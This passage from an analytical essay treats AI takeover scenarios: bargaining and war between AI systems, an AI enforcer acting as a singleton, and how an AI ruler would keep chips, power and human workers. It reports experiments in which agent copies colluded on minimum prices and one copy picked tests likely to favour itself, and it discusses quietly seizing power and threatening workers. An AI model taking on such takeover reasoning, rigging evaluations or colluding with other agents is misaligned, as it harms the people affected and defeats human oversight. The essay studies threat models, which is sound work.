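Suppose two AI systems, A and B, control everything between them, worth a total of 100. If they fought, A would have a 60% chance of winning, and the war would destroy a fifth of what they had. War would be worth 48 to A and 32 to B, so both would prefer a 60–40 split. But suppose A is growing faster and will have a 90% chance of winning next year. War will then be worth 72 to A, so A will no longer settle for 60, and B could get at most 28 from a new agreement. Since that is less than the 32 B expects from war now, B may attack now, although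 both sides would be better off if A could commit to the 60–40 split.

AI systems might be able to make commitments that people can't. If two systems could inspect each other's internal workings and confirm that each would keep its word, neither would have to rely on trust. But a model's goals are spread over billions of numbers in ways that developers can't yet read, and Salib expects AI systems to face the same difficulty. Each system would also have to make sure that the other had not hidden a copy of itself that was free to break the agreement.

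A and B could instead build a third system to enforce the terms. Forethought suggests that a lasting AI institution could begin this way if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. Such an enforcer could hold A and B to a 60–40 split however fast A grew. If it worked, it would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, even though A and B still had different goals.

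But the enforcer would have to be strong enough to defeat either A or B, and both would have to be sure that it would apply the agreement faithfully. They would therefore face the same alignment problem that might stop an AI from building a stronger successor. Each would also have to worry that the other had secretly made the enforcer loyal to itself. Systems that couldn't solve these problems would have to bargain much as people do.

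There is some evidence that current models can make and keep bargains. In a few of Anthropic's runs with Mythos 5, the copies that disagreed over programming languages held a tournament to see whose version performed best, and the losers gave up their own instructions. In one run, the copy using Rust had looked for tests that seemed neutral but would probably favour it. In another experiment, agents competing as sellers agreed on minimum prices by the third round. They matched each other's prices even when they could see only a public list.

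But when Anthropic had agents play a repeated game in which each could cooperate or cheat, they all ended up cheating at the same time. These experiments mostly tested copies of one model against each other, with nothing at stake beyond a task or a score, so they are weak evidence about whether different AI systems would keep an agreement about control of an army.

Training could also make a large difference. Anderson warns that rewarding agents for beating each other may encourage exploitation and conflict, while training them only to cooperate may make them too willing to follow a group. AI companies will probably use more of both kinds of training as they prepare agents for larger tasks, so systems a few years from now may behave quite differently from those in these experiments.

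### Power stations, chip factories and repairs

Any AI ruler would need working computers. Meta reported in 2024 that when it trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, unexpected faults interrupted the training 419 times in 54 days. Software handled most of the interruptions, and staff had to intervene substantially only three times, but software can't replace a broken chip.

If a tenth of an AI's chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, it would still have 59% of them after five years and 35% after ten. It could carry on for some time by running fewer copies. Losing electricity would be much more sudden. Gas-fired power stations need a constant supply of fuel, and buyers of large transformers have recently had to wait two years or more for delivery.

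Making new chips would be harder still, because the most advanced factories need skilled engineers, very pure chemicals and parts from many countries. An AI that ruled only one country might therefore depend on foreign suppliers, just as a human ruler who relied on AI would.

People would probably keep doing much of this work if the AI paid them. Engineers at a power station don't need to know who is buying the electricity, so an AI that had taken power quietly might keep its workforce by leaving existing companies in place. If it had taken power openly, it would have to persuade or threaten workers who could strike or sabotage its equipment.

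An AI's dependence on human workers would matter more if its copies were divided. If one group of copies controlled most of the data centres and another had the cooperation of the electrical engineers, each could shut the other down. The engineers could then demand concessions from both sides, or help one defeat the other. They would not have this opportunity if the copies shared an impartial goal.

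Forethought's argument for lasting AI institutions assumes AGI, which would eventually remove the need for human workers. An AI that took power before then would have to build enough capable robots to run mines, factories and power stations before its equipment wore out. It might well manage this if it had several years' supply of chips and human workers kept working, but probably not if most of the workers fled in the first week.
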